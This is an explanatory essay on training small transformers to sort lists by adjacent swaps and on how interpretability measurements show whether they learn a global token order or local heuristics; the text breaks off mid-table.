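# Learned Sorting as a Test of Whether Neural Networks Form Global Representations or Local Heuristics

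## The question and the background it needs

Learned sorting means training neural networks to put lists in order without giving them a sorting procedure. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are right. Even when a trained network sorts every list correctly, how it does so is still an open question. It may hold a representation of the whole problem, such as a ranking of all the symbols or a measure of how far the list is from being sorted. Or it may have learned a collection of rules that each depend on only part of the problem and together happen to give the right answers.

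### The adjacent-swap task

Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, posed this question with a very small task. The network receives a permutation, which is an ordering of the items 1 to n, and responds with one adjacent swap, which exchanges the items at positions i and i+1. The training environment makes the swap and shows the network the new list, and this repeats until the list is sorted.

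The list 2 4 1 3 can be sorted with three swaps of neighbouring items. Swapping the middle two gives 2 1 4 3, swapping the first two then gives 1 2 4 3, and swapping the last two gives 1 2 3 4. An inversion is a pair of items in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The starting list has three inversions: 2 before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3. An inversion between neighbours is called a descent, and the starting list has only one, 4 before 1.

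A person knows that 4 is larger than 1, but the network receives the items as symbols "with no predefined numerical value". The list is therefore more like *fig kiwi plum pear*, where the correct order happens to be plum, fig, pear, kiwi. The order can't be worked out from the words, so the network has to learn it from the consequences of its swaps.

A network could also sort without learning any order. Six items have 720 arrangements, and a table giving a correct swap for each would sort every list. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes the same point about tic-tac-toe. A program could predict every board position from a table of move sequences, but saying that it has a model of the game would be unhelpful.

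### Two senses of "global", and what counts as local

The phrase "global representation" can mean two things in this setting, and much depends on keeping them apart.

- **Token order** is one consistent ranking of all the symbols the network handles: plum, fig, pear, kiwi. It is a fact about the symbols and stays the same whatever list is on the table.
- A **list summary** is a quantity that depends on the whole of the current list, such as its inversion count or the final position of one of its items. It changes from list to list.

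A **local heuristic** is a rule that looks at only a small part of the input, such as two neighbouring items, or that covers only some cases. An example is "If kiwi stands directly before plum, swap them." Six symbols make fifteen pairs, so fifteen such rules would cover every possible pair of neighbours. These rules would store the order as fifteen separate facts, while a ranking stores it as a single scale. The obvious form for such a scale is an order score, a number for each token that rises or falls with the token's rank.

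These categories overlap. A network that swaps two neighbours when they are out of order reads only a small part of the list, but it may use a ranking that covers every symbol. If it does, it has a token order but no list summary. Anyone who claims that a network "discovered the global order" therefore needs to specify which sense of "global" they mean.

All three definitions come from the task, so a researcher can write down the candidate mechanisms before examining any network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also defines its heuristics and the correct comparison rule independently of any model's internals. It borrows the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Nikankin and colleagues, who instead began by finding the neurons that matter for arithmetic and then described heuristics based on what those neurons responded to. Starting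 from the task makes it easier to compare rival explanations on equal terms, but the list of candidates may not include the true mechanism.

### Inside a small transformer

Most networks in this line of research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, and in the swap task each item of the list is one token. The network represents each token by an embedding, a row of numbers that it learns during training. The length of that row is the embedding dimension, or width. A second learned embedding marks the token's position in the list, and the network usually adds the two.

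Up to this point every position carries information about its own item only. An attention head moves information between positions. From the numbers at each position i it computes three new rows: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Roughly, the query expresses what the position is looking for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. The match between position i and position j is a raw score:

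score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

The dot multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the results, and dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. (Bhalla and colleagues write "attention weights" for the formula without the softmax. Here that quantity is always the raw score.)

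Many transformers also have a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on any later one. In the swap task, this means only the last position can draw on the entire list. The network of Bhalla and colleagues consists of an embedding layer, one attention head with a causal mask, and a linear layer, which only multiplies and adds. Larger transformers stack many layers, each with several attention heads side by side, followed by a block of neurons.

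The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. The network's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The reward is +1 for a swap that leaves the list sorted and −0.001 for any other swap, and an attempt ends after 1,000 swaps if the list is still unsorted. Every swap before the last one earns the same reward whether or not it helps, so training has to assign credit for a success to the earlier swaps that led to it.

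Two outputs, the actor and the critic, share that work. The actor produces the policy, which gives a probability for each adjacent swap. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current list. When a move turns out better than the critic's estimate, training raises the probability of that move. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can shift the policy. Computing a summary of the list may help the critic even if it doesn't help the actor, because rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. For a network that sorts efficiently, a list one swap from sorted is worth 1, and a list ten swaps away is worth about 0.9.

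### Why a perfect score does not settle it

The clearest demonstration comes from sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to read 16 different numbers and write them out from smallest to largest. The runs differed only in their seed, which sets the random starting values of the parameters. Every network reached 100% accuracy at the training length, so nobody could have told them apart by their outputs at that length. The researchers then ablated (removed) the second attention layer of each trained network and tested it again. Some networks still sorted perfectly and others dropped to almost zero accuracy, with hardly any in between.

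Only the networks that used both layers could sort lists longer than any seen in training, an ability called length generalisation. The other networks failed even at the trained length when a list contained a shuffled run of consecutive numbers. Random test lists almost never contain such a run, so the measured accuracy of these networks at that length was still perfect.

A researcher can test a network on all 720 arrangements of a six-item list. That would rule out hidden failures on lists of six, but it would not show how the network sorts them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, so they agree on every input they could be given. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient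 training, and their inner workings look radically different. In the evolved network, changing a parameter tended to vary some sensible aspect of the image. The trained network had split the same regularities into disconnected pieces. When two networks agree on every input, the difference in mechanism matters only once something changes, for example when the list gets longer, a new symbol appears or the network is trained further.

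In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of further training. Their transformer learned to predict planetary orbits accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little more, to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it produced followed a nonsensical law, which differed depending on the slice of data they used. The network behaved as if it had piecemeal heuristics instead of Newton's mechanics, which would have worked for every case.

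That is good evidence about how the network performs on new tasks, but weaker evidence about what it represents internally, because poor behaviour can mislead too. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The transformers predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained impossible streets, and performance broke down when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

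Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and found a highly faithful map of intersections and streets, which the network used to navigate. Most of its errors came from losing track of its position on that map. The correction does not extend to every taxi network. In the random-walk network, 99.6% of intersections could be read from the internal activity with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 12.7% in a network trained on shortest routes.

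### Ways of looking inside

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for studying a network's internals into correlational ones, which describe what is there, and causal ones, which change something to see what happens.

The first kind includes probes, which are simple models, often linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful one might compute the quantity itself. For the taxi network, a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection at 98% of positions in rides it had not been trained on. Researchers could similarly train a probe to read the inversion count from a sorting network. Success would show that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

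Ablation tests causation by removing a part of a network and seeing what fails. Beckmann and colleagues removed the component that encodes the direction of the taxi's destination. The network still made legal turns but could no longer reliably reach distant destinations, so the ability to choose a legal move is separable from the ability to find a route.

Patching is also causal, and more specific. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as three runs. In the first, the network processes a clean input while the researcher stores its internal activity. In the second, it processes an input altered so that the answer changes. In the third, it processes the altered input again, but the researcher replaces one piece of its activity with the corresponding piece from the first run. If the original answer comes back, that piece carried information the answer depended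 on. Beckmann and colleagues used a similar method on the taxi network, subtracting the internal signal for the taxi's actual intersection and adding the signal for another. The network then chose the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when the researchers used signals for random intersections.

### Why such small tasks

Sorting six items is a useful test for a transformer because, as Bhalla and colleagues explain, the task has finitely many states, well-defined optimal solutions and intermediate steps that a person can read. Researchers can also compare the network with several known sorting procedures. If a probe finds something that looks like a ranking, they can check it against the true ranking, which is rarely possible for a language model's representation of, say, an argument. The networks also need so little compute that Bhalla and colleagues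 could train 475 of them, which guards against mistaking the result of one unusual run for a general pattern.

Findings from toy networks may carry over to large ones if similar internal mechanisms recur across tasks and models, an idea Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis. The results of Gatmiry and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their networks learned two different mechanisms despite having the same architecture, task and data.

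## What sorting by neighbour swaps requires of a solver

Using only the inversion count, we can deduce from the task alone some of what a sorting network must contain and much of what it can do without.

### Why swapping any descent is optimal

Swapping two neighbours changes the inversion count by exactly one. Every other item stays to the left of both or to the right of both, so the swapped pair is the only pair whose order changes. The count falls if that pair was a descent and rises if it was not.

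Every unsorted list has at least one descent. If a list had none, each item would be smaller than the next, and the list would be sorted.

A list with k inversions takes exactly k swaps to sort, because no swap removes more than one inversion and an unsorted list always has a descent, which can be swapped to remove one. Swapping any descent is therefore optimal, while any other swap adds two swaps to the total, since another swap is needed to undo it. Kvinge (2026), in *PermuFormer*, uses the mathematical name for this quantity, the Coxeter length of a permutation, and defines it both as the number of inversions and as the smallest number of adjacent swaps that generate the permutation.

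The list 4 2 6 1 5 3 has eight inversions, or pairs in which the larger number comes first: 4 comes before 2, 1 and 3; 2 before 1; 6 before 1, 5 and 3; and 5 before 3. Three of these pairs are descents, meaning the two numbers are neighbours: 4 2, 6 1 and 5 3. A solver that always swaps the leftmost descent goes through the following lists.

| Swaps made | List | Inversions | Descents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
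| 0 | 4 2 6 1 5 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 4 6 1 5 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 4 1 6 5 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 1 4 6 5 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 2 4 6 5 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 2 4 5 6 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 2 4 5 3 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 0 | 0 |

The inversion count falls at every step, but the number of descents goes up once, at the second swap. Bhalla and colleagues report a failure in their narrower networks that they call the "local greedy trap". On their account, such a network swaps the most obviously wrong pair of neighbours, even though fixing a larger inversion can require a temporary increase in local inversions. Descents can increase in this way, but that can't trap a solver that swaps only descents, because on six items it finishes after at most 15 swaps whichever descents it picks. A network that gets stuck must therefore have swapped a pair that was already in the right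 order, so wrong comparisons probably explain the failure better than greed does.

The rule also leaves a lot of freedom. The fully reversed list 6 5 4 3 2 1 has 292,864 shortest solutions, and they all earn the same reward. Because the task doesn't dictate which descent to swap, the descents a network tends to swap first are a clue to its mechanism.

A solver can follow the rule by checking each of the five pairs of neighbours separately and swapping any pair that is out of order. It never counts inversions or works out where an item will end up. It doesn't need to recognise a sorted list, because the environment ends the attempt once the list is sorted. A more elaborate solver could compute the inversion count of each of the five lists it might produce and pick a swap that lowers it. Both solvers would get a perfect score, and if they broke ties the same way, they would make identical moves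 on every list. Behaviour on this task therefore can't show whether a network computes a summary of the whole list.

### What a perfect score does force

A perfect score requires the right answer for every pair of tokens, because for any two tokens there is a list in which swapping them is the only correct move. That list has the items below the smaller token in order, then the larger token, then the smaller one, then everything else in order. For 2 and 5 this gives 1 5 2 3 4 6, whose only descent is 5 2. A network could get this list right by elimination if it rated the other four swaps even lower, but it would still have to rate the pair 5 2 correctly against pairs that are in order. A network that sorts every list of n items must therefore handle n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for six items and 28 for eight.

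Near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Bhalla and colleagues count a list as correct if the network picks any correct swap. Random guessing already scores about 50%, since on average half of the neighbouring pairs in a list are out of order. Only 57 of the 719 unsorted lists of six have just one such pair, so on most lists a network can avoid a comparison it gets wrong by choosing a different correct swap.

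Suppose a network handles fourteen of the fifteen comparisons correctly but never swaps 4 with 3. If it swaps another out-of-order pair of neighbours whenever there is one, it fails to choose a correct swap on only one of the 719 unsorted lists, 1 2 4 3 5 6. But every starting list with 4 ahead of 3 leads to that list, because only a direct swap can change the order of the two. A network that chooses a correct swap on 99.9% of unsorted lists could therefore fail to sort half of all lists.

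A network could store the fifteen comparisons in a table, or it could give each item an order score s and swap two neighbours when the left item's score is higher.

| | Table of comparisons | Order score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers needed for 6, 8 and 100 symbols | 15, 28 and 4,950 | 6, 8 and 100 |
| Can it contradict itself? | Yes: A before B, B before C, C before A | No |
| Effect of altering one number | One comparison can change | Every comparison with that token can change |
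| Cost of adding a seventh symbol | Six new entries | One new number |

A table of fifteen yes-or-no entries can be filled in 32,768 ways, but only 720 of them give a consistent ranking. A network that uses a table has to get each entry right separately. An order score guarantees consistency, and its mistakes should cluster among tokens of similar rank, because their scores can most easily change places. It could also decide comparisons that were absent from training.

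Attention can represent either an order score or a table of match scores, but the table may need longer queries and keys. For an order score, two numbers each are enough. If token a has the query (s(a), 1) and token b has the key (1, −s(b)), their dot product is s(a) − s(b), which is positive exactly when a has the higher score. To reproduce an arbitrary table of match scores for n symbols, the queries and keys may have to be n numbers long. A very narrow network therefore has room for an order score but perhaps not for a table. A wide one has room for either, and width alone doesn't push a network towards the order score.

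How easy the comparison is to learn depends on how the list is encoded. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (Williamson, 2023) describes a network without attention that receives a permutation as a row of numerical values and must report where its descents are. A single linear layer can do this perfectly by subtracting each value from the one before it. A network with two hidden layers learned the task for lists of 35 items within seconds.

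The same network got almost no answers right when the question was whether item i+1 stands before item i. That comparison is just as simple, but the network first has to find the positions of the two neighbouring values. The gap in accuracy disappeared when the input was a grid marking which item stands at which position.

The swap task is closer to the grid, because its tokens are symbols without a size. From a grid, a linear layer can compute the score difference s(a) − s(b) for any set of scores. It can't reproduce an arbitrary table of item pairs, because each item contributes the same amount whatever its neighbour is. In such a small network, this gives the order score an advantage unrelated to whether the network represents the whole list.

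### Where a list summary enters

The actor can manage with local checks, but the critic cannot. Suppose the network sorts optimally and the current list has k inversions. Only the last of the k swaps earns the +1, so with the small penalty for the others and the 1% discount per step, the value of the list is

V(k) = 0.99^(k−1) − 0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−2))

The sum in brackets equals (1 − 0.99^(k−1)) / 0.01, so the formula shortens to

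V(k) = 1.1 × 0.99^(k−1) − 0.1

A list's value depends only on its number of inversions. A list with one inversion has a value of 1, a list with eight has 0.925, and the fully reversed list, with fifteen, has 0.856. A perfect critic therefore gives the value 0.925 to all 101 arrangements of six items that have eight inversions.

The same result holds well beyond sorting. Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2025), in *CayleyPy RL*, treat puzzles as graphs, with one node for each arrangement and one edge for each move. Let d(s) be the smallest number of moves from arrangement s to the solved one. Then d is zero for the solved arrangement, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation

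d(s) = 1 + min d(t)

where t runs over the arrangements one move away from s. The true distance is the only solution. If every move costs 1 and there is no discount, the value of an arrangement is simply −d(s). A critic is therefore learning a distance, and for neighbour swaps that distance is the inversion count.

The pressure to learn it exactly is weak, however, because one inversion near the middle of the range changes the value by only about 0.01, and a critic that gave the same answer for every list of six would typically be off by about 0.03. The formula also assumes optimal play. A good critic for the network that never swaps 4 with 3 would mainly track which of the two comes first.

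In the networks of Bhalla and colleagues, the actor and critic are separate linear layers that read the same row of internal numbers. V(k) is almost a straight line between one and fifteen inversions, so a well-trained critic needs something close to the inversion count in that row. A probe could therefore find the count there even if the actor did not use it, which makes any probe result harder to interpret.

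### Globality degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, offer a more formal way to ask how much of an input a question depends on. Let X be an input of n tokens and Y the answer. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂ ; Y) = n^(−O(1))

X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, and P̂ for the histogram of the input, which records how often each token occurs. I is mutual information, which measures how much some facts reduce the uncertainty about another and is zero if they don't help. The right-hand side means the information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. The degree is therefore the number of positions one has to read, given the histogram, to do slightly better than guessing.

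The histogram of a random permutation is useless because every token occurs exactly once. If the item at position i is v, the chance of a descent there is (v − 1)/(n − 1). In a list of six, item 6 always starts a descent, item 1 never does, and item 4 does three times out of five. Guessing from that one item whether there is a descent is right 80% of the time, so the globality degree is 1. Knowing for certain requires two positions, but the definition only requires doing better than chance.

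Exchanging any two items changes the inversion count from odd to even or from even to odd, because the exchange always takes an odd number of neighbour swaps. If someone has read all but two positions, the two remaining items are equally likely to be in either order, and one order gives an odd count while the other gives an even one. Reading n − 2 positions therefore gives no information about whether the count is odd or even. Reading one more position determines the answer, because only one item is left for the last place. The degree is therefore n − 1, which is five for lists of six and seven for lists of eight.

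A quantity can be global, in the sense that it summarises the list, and still have a low degree. The inversion count depends on the whole list, but its degree is 1 because the first item alone gives some information about it (if it is 6, it accounts for five inversions). A network can use partial information to approach the inversion count or the critic's target gradually, but not the parity.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a question if and only if the question's degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" part for one puzzle, which asks whether points lie on the same cycle of a graph. The conjecture covers transformers without a causal mask, and they expect a mask could make some questions of higher degree learnable. Because the conjecture is about what happens as inputs grow, it doesn't apply to lists of exactly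 six.

A low globality degree does not guarantee that a model will learn a task, either. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) classes parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, as low in globality because the string's histogram is enough to answer it. But Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity. They interpret this as a training problem, since a limit on what transformers can compute would not explain it.

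For permutations, the gap between count and parity appears in a trained network. Kvinge trained PermuFormer, a transformer with 75 million parameters, on 306 permutation tasks. Linear probes could read the inversion count from its activations before it produced any output, but could read the parity only once it had begun writing out intermediate results. Kvinge notes that the parity might be present earlier in a form that linear probes miss. The scores are also averages over six ways of writing a permutation, one of which is a shortest sequence of adjacent swaps, whose length is the inversion count. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a probe that is usually off by one can score well on the count and be useless for the parity.

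Intermediate results help because they can break a question of high degree into steps of low degree. Abbe and colleagues show this with the parity of a string of bits. If the network writes down the running parity after each bit, each new entry depends on only two earlier tokens. Sorting by neighbour swaps is already divided this way. Each swap depends on two items, and the environment records the result by showing the network the updated list.

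### Variants that separate the explanations better

Since the original task can't distinguish a local solver from one with a list summary, it is worth asking which changes would.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest letting the network exchange items at any two positions. The minimum number of exchanges then depends on the list's cycles. In 4 2 6 1 5 3, position 1 holds item 4 and position 4 holds item 1, so they form a cycle. Positions 3 and 6 form another. Items 2 and 5 are already in place, so each is a cycle of length one. Exchanging two items either joins two cycles or splits one, as *Cayley graph diameters for fixed cycle types are eventually quasipolynomial* (2026) notes in passing. A sorted list of n items has n cycles, so the minimum number of exchanges is n minus the number of cycles. The example has four cycles and therefore needs 6 − 4 = 2 exchanges, 4 with 1 and 6 with 3.

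Removing inversions is no longer a safe rule when any two items can be exchanged. Exchanging 4 with 2 puts that pair in order, but it also joins two cycles, which raises the number of exchanges still needed from two to three. To judge an exchange, a solver has to determine whether the two positions are in the same cycle, which is very similar to the graph puzzle of Abbe and colleagues.

This variant on its own doesn't force a solver to summarise the list, though. Item 4 always belongs at position 4, and sending an item straight to its final place is always an optimal move, so remembering the n destinations is enough.

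Drawing the values from a larger range removes that shortcut. Suppose each list holds six different numbers between 1 and 100. In 40 17 92 5 63 28, the number 40 belongs in fourth place, while in 40 71 92 55 63 88 it belongs in first. Its place depends on how many of the other numbers are smaller, which is a list summary. With arbitrary exchanges, an optimal solver has to compute something of this kind. With neighbour swaps the local rule still works, but the larger range is useful because a table of pairs would now need 4,950 entries, while an order score would need only 100.

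A third possibility is to restrict the moves. In the LRX puzzle, which Chervov and colleagues study, the solver may rotate the whole list one place left (L) or right (R), or exchange the first two items (X). The solver can still swap any two neighbours by rotating the pair to the front, exchanging it, and rotating back, which *CayleyPy Growth* (2025) writes as LⁱXRⁱ = (i, i+1). Every list is therefore still solvable, but sorting by neighbour swaps can take more moves than necessary. For example, the list 6 1 2 3 4 5 has five inversions and a descent at the front, but exchanging the descent is a mistake because a single rotation to the left sorts the list.

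The inversion count is a poor estimate of how many moves a list needs here. The list 2 1 6 5 4 3 has only seven inversions but needs 15 moves, the most of any list of six. Chervov and colleagues used exhaustive search to confirm that the hardest list of length n needs n(n−1)/2 moves for n up to 15, and they proved that n(n−1)/2 + 3n moves are always enough. Antiufeev has since proved that some lists need at least n(n−1)/2 moves (*A Lower Bound for the Diameter of Cayley Graph*, 2026).

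To find short solutions, Chervov and colleagues train a network to estimate the distance to the sorted list. Always moving to the arrangement with the lowest estimate would be optimal if the estimates were exact, but they aren't, and the search gets stuck in local minima, where every available move leads to a higher estimate. The neighbour-swap task doesn't have this kind of greedy trap. To get around it, they use beam search, which carries many promising arrangements forward at once, and with it they solved the conjectured hardest list for n up to 44.

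The puzzle can test whether a network summarises the list only if solution length matters. The proof of the upper bound gives a step-by-step procedure that sorts any list of six in at most 33 moves, without a learned estimate of distance. Under the reward used by Bhalla and colleagues, a network that took 33 moves when 15 were enough would still receive about 0.7 instead of 0.86, so training might well produce a procedure of that sort.

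## How a trained one-layer transformer chooses a swap

Earlier networks learned to sort by neighbour swaps because researchers trained them on the steps of bubble sort, which sweeps along a list from left to right, swaps each pair of neighbours that is out of order, and repeats until the list is sorted. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on 1,216 execution traces, which record every pointer move and swap that bubble sort makes on a given list, using lists of up to 20 digits. The network sorted lists of up to about 60 digits, at which point its sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, rewrote the traces so that each routine called itself on the remaining work, which cleared the network's memory at every call. Trained on 100 of these traces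 from lists of at most two digits, their network sorted every test list, up to length 90. The same network trained on ordinary traces sorted 6.7% of lists of three digits. Both systems gave the network only the two digits at its pointers, so the comparisons were local by design.

Learning to sort was much harder without the algorithm's traces. In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) replaced the traces with a reward for success but still told the network which sub-programs to learn. When they gave it only the elementary moves and trained it on lists of up to four items, it sorted 94% of three-item lists and 1% of six-item lists. Supplying the steps doesn't guarantee that a network follows them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard network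 with every intermediate step of insertion sort as a target. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on each of their 64 test lists, but for half of those lists the network's output layer could already produce the sorted order from its internal state at step 4.

### The agents and the three measurements

Bhalla and colleagues gave their networks, which they call agents, no traces or sub-programs. The agents had only the reward for completing the sort and the small penalty for every other swap. In other respects their task is easier than the one Pierrot and colleagues set, because an agent sees the whole list at once, makes a swap with a single action, and doesn't have to decide when to stop.

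The 475 agents were trained on lists of six or eight items, with widths from 2 to 128 and several seeds. The width also set the length of the queries and keys. Each PPO update used 1,024 swaps from eight copies of the task running in parallel. Training lasted one or ten million swaps for lists of six, and two or ten million for lists of eight. If visits were spread evenly, an agent would see each of the 720 orderings of six items about 1,400 times in one million swaps, but each of the 40,320 orderings of eight items only about 250 times in ten million.

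Above width 16, 99.2% of the length-6 agents chose a correct swap on every list, but only 37.4% of the length-8 agents did. Length-8 agents tended either to be nearly perfect or to get stuck at a much lower accuracy. More training helped them. Across all widths, their average accuracy was 74.3% after two million swaps and 90.7% after ten million. It did not help the length-6 agents, whose average accuracy was 96.7% after one million swaps and 95.5% after ten million.

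Accuracy is the first of three measurements. The other two use the raw scores that the last position gives to every position, including itself. Bhalla and colleagues call these scores the last row of the attention matrix. Only the last position can draw on the whole list.

- The order measurement takes every pair of items in a list and checks whether the larger item has the higher score. The result is the share of pairs that agree.
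- The swap measurement takes the difference between each pair of neighbouring scores and ranks the possible swaps by it. The result is how often the agent's actual swap ranks first (top-1) or in the first two places (top-2).

Suppose the last row for the list 4 2 6 1 5 3 is

0.20, 0.10, 0.35, 0.05, 0.12, 0.18

The numbers in this example are invented. Item 5 has a lower score than items 3 and 4, but the other 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, so the order measurement is 87%. Subtracting each score from the one before it gives 0.10, −0.25, 0.30, −0.07 and −0.06. The third difference is the largest, so the rule predicts the third swap, which correctly exchanges 6 and 1. The first swap ranks second, and it correctly exchanges 4 and 2.

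87% is also the average that Bhalla and colleagues report for length-6 agents once the width is large enough. For accurate length-8 agents the average is 78%, though one of their graph captions gives a figure above 80% for both lengths. This means about two of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order in lists of six, and about six of the 28 in lists of eight. On the swap measurement, the accurate agents chose the largest gap on 76.2% of lists of six and 76.8% of lists of eight. They chose one of the two largest gaps on 94.0% and 92.5%, respectively.

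From these results, Bhalla and colleagues propose a circuit in which the attention head gives each token a score that rises with its rank, and the rest of the network swaps the two neighbouring tokens whose scores differ most.

### From scores to a swap

McCormick (2025) treats an attention head as two independent processes, and the proposed circuit uses both. The queries and keys compute the order score, and the values record where each score belongs.

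Let e(t) be the embedding of item t and p(j) the embedding of position j. The network adds the two, and the raw score of position j in a list of n items is

score(j) = (e(last item) + p(n)) · A · (e(item at j) + p(j))

where A combines the query and key matrices and the division by √dₖ. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms.

| Term | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| p(n) · A · e(item at j) | The item at position j |
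| p(n) · A · p(j) | The position j |
| e(last item) · A · e(item at j) | The item at position j and the last item |
| e(last item) · A · p(j) | The position j and the last item |

The first term is an order score in the strict sense, with one number per token. If training makes this score rise with rank and keeps the other terms small, the last row shows the token order. Bhalla and colleagues similarly conclude that the scores can rise with rank only if the embeddings of higher tokens lie further along some common direction.

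The other terms make a token's score vary from list to list, but the score depends only on the token's position and which item is last. In a list of six, a token can be in any of the first five positions with any of the five other items last, or it can be last itself, so it can have at most 26 different scores. The raw scores can therefore contain a token order but not a list summary such as the inversion count. Bhalla and colleagues plot the spread of each token's scores in two agents. In the agent with the best order measurement, the spreads are fairly narrow. In a randomly chosen accurate agent, they are much wider, although the averages still rise from token to token.

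Next, the network has to turn six scores into a choice between five swaps. Call the attention weights that softmax makes from the scores a₁ to a₆. Suppose the value at position 1 is the row 1 0 0 0 0 0, the value at position 2 is 0 1 0 0 0 0, and so on. The head's weighted average of the values is then

a₁ × (1 0 0 0 0 0) + a₂ × (0 1 0 0 0 0) + … = (a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ a₆)

so the head's output is the list of weights in order of position. A linear layer can now compute the output for swap i as aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁, with a coefficient of +1 for one entry, −1 for the next and 0 for the others. The policy gives the highest probability to the largest of these five differences. If the scores fall with rank instead of rising, the layer only has to reverse the signs.

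Adding the same amount to all five outputs doesn't change the policy, so only four independent differences between them matter. The network can therefore represent position with four numbers instead of six separate slots. The order score takes one more number, so the clean form of the circuit fits into a width of five for lists of six. By the same count, it fits into a width of seven for lists of eight.

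Attention patterns can be misleading even in small models. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes transformers, including one with a single layer, trained to copy strings of brackets. Some of their attention patterns looked meaningful but had nothing to do with copying, because a transformer can pass information along other routes.

The swap task leaves less room for that. Each list contains every item once and every position once. If the network only adds the two embeddings before the head, spreading the last position's attention evenly would therefore give the same average of the values for all 720 lists. Apart from the identity of the last item, everything the network learns about the arrangement has to pass through the attention weights. Any agent that sorts well would therefore show some relation between tokens and weights, but the result is informative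 because this relation looks like a scale.

The critic, which has to estimate how far the list is from sorted, could use the same output. A linear layer can multiply each position number by the weight at that position and sum the results. If the weights were evenly spaced by rank, this sum would have a correlation of −0.98 with the inversion count across all lists of six. Such a summary of the list requires only an order score and a record of positions, so the actor may still compare only neighbours even if the critic has one.

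### Which gaps the network can use

Bhalla and colleagues define the last row using the formula without the softmax, but describe its values as lying between 0 and 1. Attention weights fall in that range, but raw scores can be negative or much larger than 1. It is unclear which they measured.

Applying softmax doesn't affect the order measurement, because it never changes which of two scores is higher, but it does change the sizes of the gaps. For example, the list 3 4 1 2 6 5 has two descents, 4 1 and 6 5. If each item's raw score equals its rank, the gaps are 3 and 1, and the rule picks 4 1. After softmax, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.40, and the rule picks 6 5.

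In a transformer with an ordinary softmax, only the attention weights multiply the values, so only the gaps between those weights can directly influence the swap. If Bhalla and colleagues ranked the swaps by raw scores instead, some moves that seem to break the rule may follow it. The two rankings differ more as the scores get steeper. When the scores are very steep, the left item's weight is so much larger than its smaller neighbour's that the rule becomes "swap the descent that starts with the largest item".

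### Comparison with a random choice of descent

A top-2 match of 94% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a correct swap already has a good chance of being one of the two largest gaps. A better baseline is a solver that picks a descent at random. Any descent is a correct swap, so this solver always swaps correctly but has no preference among the correct swaps.

Assume that the order score is perfect. The largest gap is then always a descent, and in a list with d descents the random solver picks it with probability 1/d. Of the 719 unsorted lists of six, 57 have one descent, 302 have two, 302 have three, 57 have four and one has five. (These counts are known as Eulerian numbers.) The average chance of a top-1 match is therefore

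(57 × 1 + 302 × 1/2 + 302 × 1/3 + 57 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/5) / 719 = 0.449

The probability of a top-2 match is 1 when a list has one or two descents and 2/d when it has d descents, for d greater than 2. For lists of eight, the same calculation uses 247, 4,293, 15,619, 15,619, 4,293, 247 and 1 as the numbers of orderings with one to seven descents.

| | Length 6, top-1 | Length 6, top-2 | Length 8, top-1 | Length 8, top-2 |
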